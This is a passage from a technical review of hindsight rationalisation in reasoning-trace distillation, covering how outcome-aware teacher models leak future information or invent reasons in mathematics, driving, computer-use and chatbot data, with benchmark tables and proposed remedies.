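In all of these experiments, each model was its own teacher. He, Li and colleagues also ran one test with a stronger teacher, the closest of their experiments to hindsight rationalisation. In that test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 taught Qwen3-1.7B, with or without access to the solution. Kaur and colleagues ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

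| Teacher | Thinking mode | Tests | Student before training | After a blind teacher | After a teacher that saw the solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | Seven, mostly mathematics | 35.6 | 53.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | Three mathematics competitions | 37.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |

Seeing the solution made the teacher less useful in both cases. With the 4B teacher, the difference was small compared with the gain from distillation. The student gained 15.6 points when the teacher saw the solution and 18.0 when it didn't, though on one of the seven tests seeing the solution gave slightly better results. In the other case, the student already produced long reasoning, so it had less to gain. Its score rose slightly when the teacher didn't see the solution and fell slightly when it did.

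Kaur and colleagues also looked at individual words. In one attempt that ended at a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The teacher that saw the solution gave "wait" a probability about 140 times lower than the student did, so training discouraged the student from reconsidering an attempt that was going wrong. Training with this teacher reduced the student's use of "wait" from 3.9 to 2.5 times per thousand tokens, while training with a teacher that hadn't seen the solution reduced it only to 3.8. Kaur and colleagues say this doesn't prove that the missing words caused the lower scores.

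Both tests differ from hindsight rationalisation in important ways. In both, the teacher saw a worked solution instead of just an outcome, and it scored text that the student had written, whereas a teacher that writes look-ahead traces writes all the text itself. Both teachers are also much weaker than gWorld's.

### Where shorter traces are good enough

Losing doubt doesn't always hurt performance. Kim and colleagues point out that the distillation method that damaged their mathematics students works well in chemistry, where it beats GRPO with much shorter responses. They think the variety of problems explains the difference. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same types. Expressing doubt is therefore less useful, because the student has already practised each procedure hundreds of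 times.

To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer problems, the distilled student quickly scored well on the training set, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO. But on competition problems the student hadn't seen, distillation hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. Short, confident traces are therefore fine for repeated tasks, but a model that scores well on those tasks may have become worse at others.

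Phone screens may be closer to chemistry in this respect, since many taps have one of a few familiar effects. In mathematics, writing "maybe" can prompt a check that settles the matter, but in a prediction about the undo strip it can only warn the reader. Training on look-ahead traces that leave out doubt is therefore more likely to make a world model overconfident than to stop it from searching. In their companion paper, Kim and colleagues also expect agents to need less stated doubt, because the results of their actions can reveal mistakes, but they don't test this.

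The effects also vary widely between models and setups. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each as its own teacher. Many of the students wrote longer responses after training, yet often scored lower. The loss function may be one reason for the extra length. Like many such projects, this study caps how much each possible token can add to the loss, and He, Li and colleagues show that a very low cap can push the student away from the teacher.

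How the student answers during training also matters. Zhang, Chow and colleagues changed only what the student wrote, keeping the teacher and the solutions the same. Training on short, direct answers improved the student's later performance with thinking mode on, while training on long thinking traces made it worse. In Qwen3-1.7B, much of the improvement appeared even when the teacher saw no solution. Model size matters too. According to *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), when an attempt had gone wrong, a teacher that saw the solution could choose how to continue. This raised a 1.7B model's success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% but made no reliable difference for 4B or 8B models.

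Researchers also disagree about how much the teacher should see. Kaur and colleagues found that showing it only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution. Li, Xue and colleagues found the reverse. Accuracy averaged over five models rose by 0.9 points with full solutions and fell by 3.7 points with answers alone when training attempts were limited to 256 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B improved even when the teacher saw wrong answers, from 34.0% to between 40.8% and 42.2%, compared with 39.9% when the teacher saw correct whole-number answers. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in both cases.

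## What goes wrong when the teacher explains a recorded decision?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no similar check exists for the reasons behind a recorded decision. A dashcam clip or a log of mouse clicks shows what a person did, not why. A teacher that explains the choice afterwards may cite a cause that became visible only after the decision, which is a form of leakage. It may also invent a plausible reason, based on things the person could see, that didn't influence the action. Anyone with the recording can catch the first error by checking whether the cause appeared after the decision. An invented reason is much harder to catch because the recording usually doesn't contain the person's real reason.

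### A car that brakes early

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and a parked van hides one end of it. The driver starts to brake 2.5 seconds into the clip. At 4 seconds, a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. A teacher that has watched the whole clip might write this leaking explanation:

> The car brakes because a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing from behind the van.

The student receives only the first 2 seconds, which show no pedestrian. An admissible explanation has to rely on those 2 seconds:

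> The car brakes because a parked van hides one end of the crossing, and someone could step out from behind it.

A student trained on many leaking explanations learns to report people it can't see. An engineer who reads its traces would think the cameras had detected a pedestrian. The admissible explanation teaches a rule that works at any crossing with a hidden end, whether or not anyone appears.

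The teacher's explanation may still be false. Perhaps the driver braked while looking for a parking space, and the pedestrian's arrival was a coincidence. Restricting the teacher to the first 2 seconds gives the student a reason it can use, but the driver may have had a different one. A sensible invented reason may even be more useful than the true one for training a student to drive well, though it is no use to someone who wants to know why the driver braked.

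### Faults in earlier driving data

In November 2025, NVIDIA researchers described a driving model that writes a short reasoning trace before it plans a path. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), they report three faults in the reasoning data that others had published for such models:

- Some traces were vague. They told the driver to be cautious, for example, without naming an action such as slowing down or changing lanes.
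- Some gave superficial reasons, such as sunny weather or a wide road, that had no direct bearing on what the car did.
- Some cited events from later in the clip, because the people or models writing them had seen the whole video. The researchers call this causal confusion.

The superficial reasons are a milder form of the invented ones. The weather really was sunny, but the driver would probably have done the same if it had been cloudy.

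### Restricting causes to the past

The researchers' own dataset, Chain of Causation, has 700,000 video segments. The student sees 2 seconds of driving and must predict the car's path over the next 6. Human annotators label a segment as follows:

1. They work from a key moment, usually about half a second before the car starts to brake, steer or speed up.
2. They list the possible causes visible in the 2 seconds before that moment, such as a stopped car or a narrowing lane.
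3. They watch all 8 seconds and choose the first decision the driver made after the key moment. They can pick at most one of seven decisions about speed and one of eight about steering. They also discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving.
4. They write a trace that explains the decision using only the causes already on the list, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant.
5. A second annotator checks the result, and experienced auditors check 10% to 20% of the segments again.

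The checkers prefer the immediate cause to a background condition. If the car stops behind another car at a red light, the trace should cite the car in front. If nothing on the list explains the decision, the annotator marks the cause as unobserved, so there is no need to invent one.

The teacher's explanation depends heavily on the choice of key moment. Drivers usually take longer than half a second to react, so whatever made the driver brake had probably already happened by the key moment. In the crossing example, the key moment falls at 2 seconds, when the van is in view but the pedestrian isn't.

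Human labelling is slow, so the researchers had large models such as GPT-5 label most of the data. The restriction on these labels is much weaker. GPT-5 receives the whole clip and the car's future path, and is told to take causes only from the first 2 seconds, so it can use the future more easily than if that information were withheld.

Hindsight can also affect which of the visible causes GPT-5 mentions. It ranks the causes by importance and keeps those it classifies as having influenced the decision. If the first 2 seconds show the van, a cyclist on the far side and a wet road, GPT-5 will probably choose the van because it has also seen the pedestrian emerge. The trace then depends on what happened later, even though it mentions only what was visible in those 2 seconds.

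To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, such as whether the stated cause explained the decision. Its answers agreed with human ones 92% of the time. The structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form traces. But the structured method also used a fixed list of decisions and a separate list of causes, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the restriction to past events.

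### What the traces changed in driving

The researchers fine-tuned models far smaller than GPT-5, with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters, on the same driving data in three ways. Some models learned to predict only the path, some first wrote brief action labels such as "steer left", and some first wrote full traces. Each model proposed six paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six.

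| Test | Student size | Path only (m) | Action labels and path (m) | Full traces and path (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary clips, route not given | 0.5B | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary clips, route not given | 3B | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary clips, route given | 0.5B | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult clips, route given | 0.5B | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Full traces gave the lowest error every time. The improvement over predicting only the path ranged from under 2% in the first row to nearly 13% on difficult clips. Action labels alone provided about half of the gain on difficult clips and over 70% of the gain for the 3B model. The causes seem to help, but a good part of the benefit comes from having the model output an action before it predicts the path.

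The researchers also tested the models in a simulator on 75 difficult 20-second scenarios. The model that wrote traces left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the model trained only on paths. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which the abstract calls a 25% reduction. The difference is about one scenario, and the margins of error are 2 to 3 points. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. When the researchers left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the distances were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.87 km.

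These tests support training on structured explanations, but none compares traces that leak with traces that don't, so they don't show how much harm future causes do. The researchers attribute the gains to automatic labels and plan to add more training on human labels later, so the strict human procedure probably contributed little to these results.

After this training, the behaviour stated in the 0.5B model's traces agreed with its planned path only 62% of the time, by a simple rule-based check. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward traces that resembled the reference explanations. The average grade for reasoning rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement with the path fell to 53% and the path error rose slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 m. (This error is for the model's single most likely path, so it is higher than those in the table.) Adding a reward for agreement raised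 agreement to 85% and cut the error to 1.92 m. However, agreement doesn't show that the model chose the path for the reason it gave.

### When the future path gets into the causes

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, adapted this method to roadworks, where cones and barriers replace the usual lane markings. Their student was Qwen3-VL-8B, and their teachers were Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-5.2. The teacher labels each decision in four steps:

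1. It sees three frames up to the key moment and three after it, with the driver's past and future path drawn on them, and picks the decision from a fixed list.
2. It sees only the three frames up to the key moment and identifies the causes.
3. It sees no images and combines the decision and the causes into a sentence of the form "decision because causes".
4. GPT-5.2 compares the result with frames from the whole clip and scores it. Jiang and colleagues keep only results that score at least 8 out of 10.

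Withholding later frames in the second step is a stronger safeguard than telling the teacher to ignore them. But the teacher also receives a list of nearby objects at every step, and the list marks each object as on or off the car's path. Jiang and colleagues calculate those marks from the path the driver took afterwards. An object at position $(x, y)$ in an image of height $H$ counts as on the path if

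$$|x - x_{\text{future}}(y)| \le 60 + 190\,\frac{y}{H},$$

where $x_{\text{future}}(y)$ is the horizontal position of the future path at that height, and distances are in pixels. So the future path still reaches the step that identifies causes, as well as the two steps after it.

Suppose a row of cones divides the road and a car could pass on either side. If the driver goes right, the list marks objects on the right as on the path. If another driver goes left in an identical scene, the list marks those on the left instead. In both cases, the teacher can present the marks as facts about the scene and write that the car steers towards the side where the cones mark its path. The student sees the same cones both times, so it can only guess which side its trace should describe.

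Some of this information is harmless, because a driver at the key moment usually knows which way they mean to go. But the path also records reactions to later events. If a worker steps into the road 3 seconds later and the driver swerves, the swerve changes which objects count as on the path. The marks can also hide the real cause. A cone that made the driver change lanes may end up outside the new path, so it appears in the list as background.

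Jiang and colleagues say that their method rules out leakage because the trained student never receives the list or the future path. This prevents the student from reading off the answer during a test, but information about the future can still enter the traces it trains on.

The table shows the results with GPT-5.2's labels. Path error is in pixels, and a collision means the predicted path crosses an obstacle.

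| What the student learned to write | Path error | Collisions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path only | 12.10 | 14.66 |
| Trace and path | 11.87 | 12.34 |
| Trace, steering label and path | 11.01 | 11.49 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 10.68 | 7.03 |

According to the paper's abstract, its causal reasoning reduced the error by 9%, but the traces alone reduced it by only 2%. The rest came when students also learned a steering label, one of five options from "sharp steer left" to "sharp steer right". No student learned the label alone, so the label may account for most of the gain.

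The object list made little difference when GPT-5.2 wrote the traces without the steering label. The error was 11.91 without the list and 11.87 with it. When the label was added, the gap was larger, with an error of 11.37 without the list and 11.01 with it. The list contains ordinary facts about cones and barriers as well as the marks, so these figures don't show whether the leak helped or hurt. Removing only the marks would test that.

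### Reasons for recorded clicks

Computer use has the same problem, though it is less dangerous there. Suppose someone wants larger text, opens the settings menu and clicks "Display". A teacher that knows about the click will probably write that text size is usually found under "Display", but the person may have been trying menu entries at random.

*UI-TARS* (2025) describes this problem in ByteDance's work on models that operate phones and computers from screenshots. For each step in their recordings of people's actions, the researchers first gave a vision-language model the task, the earlier steps, the current screen and the recorded action, and asked it for the thought behind the action. They concluded that some of these thoughts were false positives, which fitted the action on the surface but contained reasoning that wouldn't have led anyone to choose it.

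The researchers then used rejection sampling, with an early version of UI-TARS as its own teacher. The model generated several pairs of thoughts and actions at each step without seeing the recorded action, and the researchers selected a thought whose action matched the recording.

A matching action is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a matching answer in mathematics, because there are few sensible actions to choose from on a screen. A model that picked at random from six menu entries would choose the recorded one at least once in eight attempts about 77% of the time, regardless of its thoughts. The method also produces no thought for a step when no attempt matches, a problem that Zhu and colleagues had with command-line agents. The ByteDance researchers added thoughts to all their recordings, so the steps without a match presumably kept the thoughts written by a model that had seen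 the recorded action.

Their experiments compare the 7B model when it thinks before acting and when it acts directly, but they don't compare the two kinds of thought. With one attempt per step, thinking made the model slightly worse on three benchmarks similar to its training data, and the researchers noticed thoughts about objects that weren't on the screen. Thinking helped when the model had 16 or 64 attempts and only the best counted. On AndroidWorld, for which the model had no training data, thinking clearly helped even with one attempt.

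Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, let the teacher see the recorded action and tried to improve the explanations in other ways. The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote reasoning for 22,625 desktop tasks, with a red marker showing where the person clicked. In a separate role, it compared the screens before and after each action to look for mistakes. The student doesn't train on the mistaken steps, but the reasoning for later steps can mention them. This use of hindsight is legitimate because the student can see what its last action did by the next step.

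Wang and colleagues also found that the student's input could leak the answer. A frame taken just before a click often shows the mouse pointer already on the correct button, so a student could learn to click wherever the pointer is. To prevent this, they used a frame from before the pointer started to move.

They tested their choices on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, mostly with Qwen2-VL-7B as the student. A student trained on recorded actions with a basic recipe completed 4.4% of the tasks, and one trained with the full method completed 18.5%, but the full method also changed things other than the reasoning. In a narrower comparison, replacing short explanations with longer ones that included a check for past mistakes raised the completion rate from 11.5% to 15.3%. The teacher saw the recorded action in both cases, so this comparison supports richer explanations but doesn't test whether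 seeing the action does harm.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) treats the recorded action as only a reference and lets the teacher choose a different one if it has a good enough reason. This should reduce invented reasons, since the teacher no longer has to justify a mistaken click. A later filter checks for steps where the reasoning and the action don't match.

Hiding later events from the teacher keeps it from citing them as reasons for a decision, but can make it more likely to invent reasons, because the best evidence for why someone acted often comes later. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), which turns screen recordings into training data, shows the teacher the screen after each action and a transcript of what the narrator says up to a minute later. The narrator may well explain the click in that minute, which is better evidence than the earlier screen alone. But the transcript may also describe an error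 message that nobody expected, which could not have been a reason for the click.

*The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) makes a similar point about phones. Someone who taps an unlabelled icon may know from experience what it does, but a teacher that sees only the current screen has to guess. The next screen shows what the icon does. If it opens the archive every time, the student can learn that and use it in future. But the next screen may also show a message that happened to arrive at that moment. A trace that gives the message as the reason for the tap is wrong because the person hadn't seen it yet, just as the driver couldn't have braked for a pedestrian nobody could see.

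## Can the teacher be told to write as if it had not seen the outcome?

Developers often show the teacher the outcome and tell it to write as if it hadn't seen it. gWorld's prompt does this with the next phone screen. The instruction is easy to add and the traces usually read well, but the outcome may still influence what the teacher writes.

In other tasks, models are bad at ignoring what they know when told to. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models answered forecasting questions about events they already knew about, with an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date. They stopped referring to later events, but their forecasts still differed from those made without that knowledge. Models trained for reasoning wrote cleaner reasoning traces, but their forecasts differed more. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues at the company Dalpha had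 models play survey respondents who knew little or nothing about a product. The models' ratings still reflected knowledge that such people couldn't have.

### Three measures of dependence

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of the problem in training data. Qwen3-Max wrote a polished response to each of 10,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then received each question with its response and wrote reasoning that leads from one to the other. Because the responses are open-ended text, the reasoning can leak much more than a single number.

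Suppose the question is "Which plant would suit a dark hallway?" and the response is "A snake plant, because it tolerates shade." The trace reads:

> A dark hallway gets almost no sun, so it needs a plant that tolerates shade.

Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the response and $r$ for the trace. Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's own vocabulary that turns up in the trace:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min\big(n_r(w),\, n_y(w)\big)}{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\, n_y(w)}.$$

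The sums run over content words in the response that don't appear in the question. $n_r(w)$ and $n_y(w)$ are the number of times the word $w$ appears in the trace and in the response, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight. If "snake" has weight 5, "shade" 3 and "tolerates" 2, the trace scores 5/10, or 50%.

Trajectory anchoring is the average amount by which seeing the response reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace:

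$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_t \Big[ H(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid x, y, r_{<t}) \Big].$$

If the uncertainty averages 0.9 without the response and 0.6 with it, the score is 0.3. Peng and colleagues measured it at five points in each trace to save computation. The score is a rough per-token version of the mutual information that training cannot remove from the student's loss. It uses the model's own predictions made without the response, whereas the theory uses an ideal student's.

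Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the response's surprise that the trace removes. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token of the response,

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(y \mid x, r) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)},$$

and negative values count as zero. If $\ell$ is −2.0 bits given the question alone and −1.6 bits once the model has also read the trace, the score is 20%.

A high probabilistic score isn't always a fault, because a sound derivation should make its conclusion easier to predict. Lin and colleagues measure a trace's usefulness by nearly the same quantity, the probability of the correct answer given the trace, and they want it to be high. Peng and colleagues worry about scores higher than honest reasoning would explain. This concern makes more sense for an open-ended response than for the answer to a sum, because reasoning shouldn't determine the exact wording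 of an open-ended response.

### What a ban on hints changes

The neutral prompt asks the model to explain the thinking that leads to the response. A second version tells the model three times not to state or hint at anything in the response. A third adds that the model must show no sign of having seen the response and will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" if it does.

The table uses a display scale on which 0 is the average blind trace and 50 is the middle of the four methods, so the scores aren't percentages. Peng and colleagues proposed the skeleton method as the remedy.

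| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Ban on hints | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Ban with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The ban barely reduced the overlap in words, and it made the model's choice of each next token depend more on the response. Given the response, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell by a raw average of 0.315 without the ban and 0.347 with it, compared with 0.023 for blind traces. Most of the dependence therefore comes from seeing the response at all, and the ban increased it by about a tenth.

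There is good evidence that the ban fails to remove the dependence, but it is much less certain that the ban makes things worse. When Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, the trajectory score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the ban and to 50.4 with the threats. They had also reported an increase on an earlier measure, but dropped that measure after a recalibration made the increase from the plain ban disappear. The ban hardly changed two judge models' ratings of how answer-driven 500 traces looked. Claude Opus 4.6's rating went from 3.56 to 3.59 with the ban, and GPT-5.4's went from 4.48 to 4.38.

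Peng and colleagues explain the increase by analogy with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's 1994 theory of thought suppression. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, supposedly because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. Likewise, a model that must not reveal a response may have to keep track of it to avoid it.

Nobody has tested this interpretation inside a model. If it is right, a ban should increase the model's attention to the response and make the response easier to read from the model's internal activity. Peng and colleagues list these predictions but leave testing them to later work. There are also more mundane explanations. A trace written to avoid a response contains steps that are hard to predict without knowing what is being avoided. The prompts with the ban also drop a phrase asking for reasoning "from the question to your solutions",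 so the ban isn't the only change.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) ran a test that doesn't depend on any measure of uncertainty. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and had it write a story. A reader model, usually the same model, then saw two stories and a secret word and tried to pick the story written with that secret. Guessing would be right half the time. No story contained its secret word, but for five of the seven writer models, the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time. When the secret was "violin", one story described a slender stringed instrument of glowing wood.

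Models given a stricter instruction, to avoid every theme or image associated with the secret word, wrote stories that were conspicuously far from it. When the word was "patience", one model wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. For six of the seven models, the reader then picked the wrong story at least 70% of the time, so reversing its choice would usually have given the right one.

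These results don't support the strong version of the white-bear explanation, because telling models to keep the secret helped most of them. Without that instruction, the reader was right at least 97% of the time for four of five models, and the instruction lowered this by 20 points or more. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reader was right 78% of the time with or without it. Leakage also grew with model size. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't reveal the secret, while the reader was right 84% of the time for the 70-billion model. This is a concern for hindsight rationalisation, because the teacher is usually the largest model the developer can afford.

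Leakage also seems to depend on how much freedom a model has in choosing what to write. The models leaked nothing in short jokes, and only one of five leaked in five-paragraph essays. A reasoning trace is more constrained than a story, so it may leak less than these figures suggest.

### Writing a skeleton first

The remedy proposed by Peng and colleagues gives the model something to aim at instead of something to avoid. In *structural skeleton-guided reasoning*, the model first writes a numbered outline. Each line has one of eight tags (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short note on what the step does, without its result. The note may say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". For the hallway question, an outline might be:

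> Plan: work out what the hallway lacks.
> Retrieve: recall how much light common houseplants need.
> Evaluate: check which would cope.
> Summarise: recommend one and say why.

The model then writes the full trace, with one paragraph for each line of the skeleton. It can see the response during both stages, so the skeleton redirects the model without hiding the response from it. Holtzman and West found something similar when they told writers to focus on a different word. For Llama 4, the reader did no better than chance at identifying the real secret, and the decoy word leaked instead.

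Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the skeleton can reveal about the response. With $n$ steps and eight possible tags, the tags carry at most $n \log_2 8 = 3n$ bits. The limit also includes whatever information the notes leak and a small amount for the number of steps. It is a loose limit, since ten steps allow 30 bits, enough to pick one response out of a billion. For a tap with two possible outcomes, a single tag could reveal the outcome. The proof also doesn't cover the second stage, when the model writes the trace with the response still in view.

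In practice, the skeleton lowered all three scores. The raw trajectory figure fell to 0.228, still about ten times the figure for blind traces. On Qwen3-8B, the trajectory score fell less, from 49.6 to 43.4. The timing of the leak is also a slight concern because, in mathematics, early disclosure did the most harm. A quarter of the way through, skeleton traces had made the response more predictable by 0.037 bits per token, compared with 0.014 for neutral traces. By the end, the increase was smaller for skeleton traces (0.111) than for neutral ones (0.141).

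Models don't always follow the skeleton format, so Peng and colleagues also made a distilled version. They had Qwen3-Max write reasoning traces for a set of questions and responses, and Qwen3-235B convert the traces into skeletons. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on the results and used the fine-tuned model to write traces for the students.

### What the students learned

For the student experiments, Qwen3-235B wrote traces for 100,000 chatbot questions after seeing the polished responses. The students were much smaller, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard uses a judge model to score answers to difficult open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following its instructions over several turns of conversation.

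| Traces used for training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Ban on hints | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Ban with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, distilled | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

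Training on neutral hindsight traces cut the 8B student's AIME score by more than half, from the equivalent of 21 problems solved out of 30 to 10. Using distilled skeleton traces instead recovered about 30% of that loss. On both tests where the untrained score is known, the student scored lower after training on any version of the traces than before. Qwen3-32B's AIME score fell from 73.3 to 56.7 with neutral traces and to 59.2 with distilled skeletons.

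Peng and colleagues blame the AIME collapse largely on the answer-driven style of the traces, though they add that the training questions contain little competition mathematics. No student trained on blind traces for the same questions took the AIME test, so the share of the collapse due to hindsight is unknown. The length of the traces may also matter a lot. In the earlier analysis, the skeleton traces averaged 356 tokens and the neutral ones were only slightly longer, whereas a reasoning model can need thousands for a competition problem. Fine-tuning on 100,000 short traces could damage a model's ability to reason at length even if the teacher had never seen a response.

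One comparison with blind generation, scored on ArenaHard, used 16,000 questions and Qwen3-Max-Preview as the teacher. Training on single blind attempts scored 45.2, and training on the best of three, chosen by the teacher, scored 46.7. Neutral hindsight traces scored lower than both, at 44.0. Prompted skeletons scored 48.2 and distilled skeletons 55.1. With Kimi 2.5 as the teacher, the order was the same, but prompted skeletons beat the best of three blind attempts by only 0.4 points.

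So plain hindsight produced worse students than a teacher that had not seen the response, even though the hindsight students presumably also learned from the more polished responses. Those responses could easily explain the small lead of the prompted skeletons. The distilled version's lead is harder to dismiss, though part of it may come from the extra reasoning that Qwen3-Max wrote to train its teacher. The training formulas are also puzzling, because they place the known response in the student's input, although a student in use is given only the question.

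The 8B student's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2 when the model wrote the outline and the reasoning together instead of finishing the outline first. Removing the notes lowered the score to 53.4, and removing the tags lowered it to 55.8. Planning before writing seems to matter more than the tags.

### Forbidding a mention or limiting a role

These results seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiments, in which a different instruction removed most of the harm even though the teacher could still see the answer.

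However, a ban only restricts what the model writes, and the model still has to explain a response it has already seen. The milder prompts in mathematics gave it a different task. The derive-first prompt, which is partly a ban because the model must hold back the answer until the end, helped less than a neutral prompt called "final-check". That fits the findings of Peng and colleagues, though one comparison between prompts is weak evidence.

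Whether the teacher can ignore the outcome also depends on the task. A model that can solve a mathematics problem can set aside the given answer and work it out again. But it can't work out someone else's open-ended response from the question alone, because the response contains dozens of choices that could have been made differently. If the reasoning trace has to lead to that exact response, the model must consult it.

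The two groups also measured different things, so their findings don't really contradict each other. Lee and colleagues compared students' accuracy, while the finding that a ban backfires is about how the traces are written. In the table above, students' benchmark results don't closely follow the trajectory score. Students trained with the ban did slightly better than the neutral group on ArenaHard, worse on MultiChallenge and about the same on AIME. Neither group tested a final-check prompt for open-ended responses, which would be the obvious next step.

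### Repairing the student's own draft

A method from October 2026 limits the answer's role in another way, by letting the student write first. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, call it ReDiST and use it for questions whose answers require linking facts from several supplied passages. The main student is Qwen3-8B and the teacher is Qwen3-14B, less than twice its size. For each of 4,000 training questions from a set called MuSiQue, the method works as follows:

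1. The student makes four attempts. A frozen copy of the student scores them, and the best one becomes the draft, with preference for attempts that reach the right answer.
2. If the draft is right, the teacher tidies it up without receiving the answer separately.
3. If the draft is wrong, the teacher also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning. The prompt calls the answer "a checking hint, not evidence" and forbids inventing facts to justify it.
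4. The frozen student reads each version and tries to answer the question. Of the versions that lead it to the right answer, the method keeps the one that makes that answer most probable.

Of 1,625 wrong drafts, 1,004 received a usable repair. For the other 621, the student trained on the answer alone. Repairs changed about 30% of the text on average, while tidying changed about 1%.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. Every student trained only on MuSiQue questions. 2Wiki and HotpotQA are similar tests from other sources. The margin of error is about 3 points.

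| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| STaR | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Blind teacher traces, selected to suit the student | 56.8 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |
| ReDiST, teacher doesn't see the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| ReDiST, wrong drafts left unrepaired | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

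The leading methods' results on MuSiQue are too close to rank. ReDiST clearly leads on 2Wiki, but its training set covered 3,691 questions, while the blind traces covered only 2,477.

In the second-to-last row, the teacher had the same access to the answer but wrote from scratch instead of revising the student's draft, and the 2Wiki score fell by 20 points, to below that of the untrained student. Starting from the student's draft accounts for how likely the student was to write the trace, which is the part of the ideal posterior that a hindsight prompt leaves out.

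It is less clear how much the repairs themselves helped. In the last row, the wrong drafts stayed in the training set with the correct answer attached, so the reasoning led to one answer and the target was another. The same kind of mismatch may have handicapped gWorld's blind traces. Some of the 6 points that repair added on 2Wiki may come from removing these contradictions.

Li, Shi and colleagues don't measure leakage, and their safeguards against it are weak. Automatic filters remove traces that state the answer outright, but not ones that rely on it without saying so. The last step also favours traces that make the answer very probable, so it selects for the quantity that Peng and colleagues try to reduce. Nobody compared the "checking hint" wording with any other, so the results can't be attributed to it in particular. However, leakage matters less on this task because the passages contain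 the facts needed to reach the answer. A stronger student could therefore find everything that a sound repair adds.

### Look-ahead prompts with the same ban

The evidence on bans gives little reason to trust the ban in gWorld's prompt. A next screen is more like an open-ended response than the answer to a sum. The teacher is also large, and larger models were more likely to leak in the story test. A ban may even make quality control harder, because a filter that searches for phrases like "the next screenshot shows" will miss leaks worded without them.

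The prompt's other instruction, to focus on changes that are predictable from the current screen, is more promising because it tells the teacher what to do. It is closer to final-check than to a ban. But nobody has compared students trained on explanations written with and without that instruction.

The other remedies would need changes before they suited phone screens. For the tap on the bin icon, a skeleton might include the line "check for a notice at the bottom of the screen". This doesn't state the result, but a teacher that hadn't seen the undo strip would have had little reason to write it. With repair, if the student's draft predicts a confirmation box, the teacher will correct it even though the guess was reasonable and nothing in the basket shows that it was wrong. A repair based on a set of passages can point to the fact that the student missed, but a phone screen may not contain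 such a fact.

Trajectory anchoring could still help if developers applied it to single words. They could run the student over a finished trace twice, with and without the next screen in view, and look for words that the next screen makes much easier to predict. The word "undo" should be one of them. "£30" should be about as easy to predict either way, because the student can do the subtraction. An average over the whole trace would hide the change in "undo" among hundreds of ordinary words. The check would also flag some harmless differences in phrasing, so someone would have to review the flagged words.

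## Can outcomes teach an agent foresight without making it copy hindsight?

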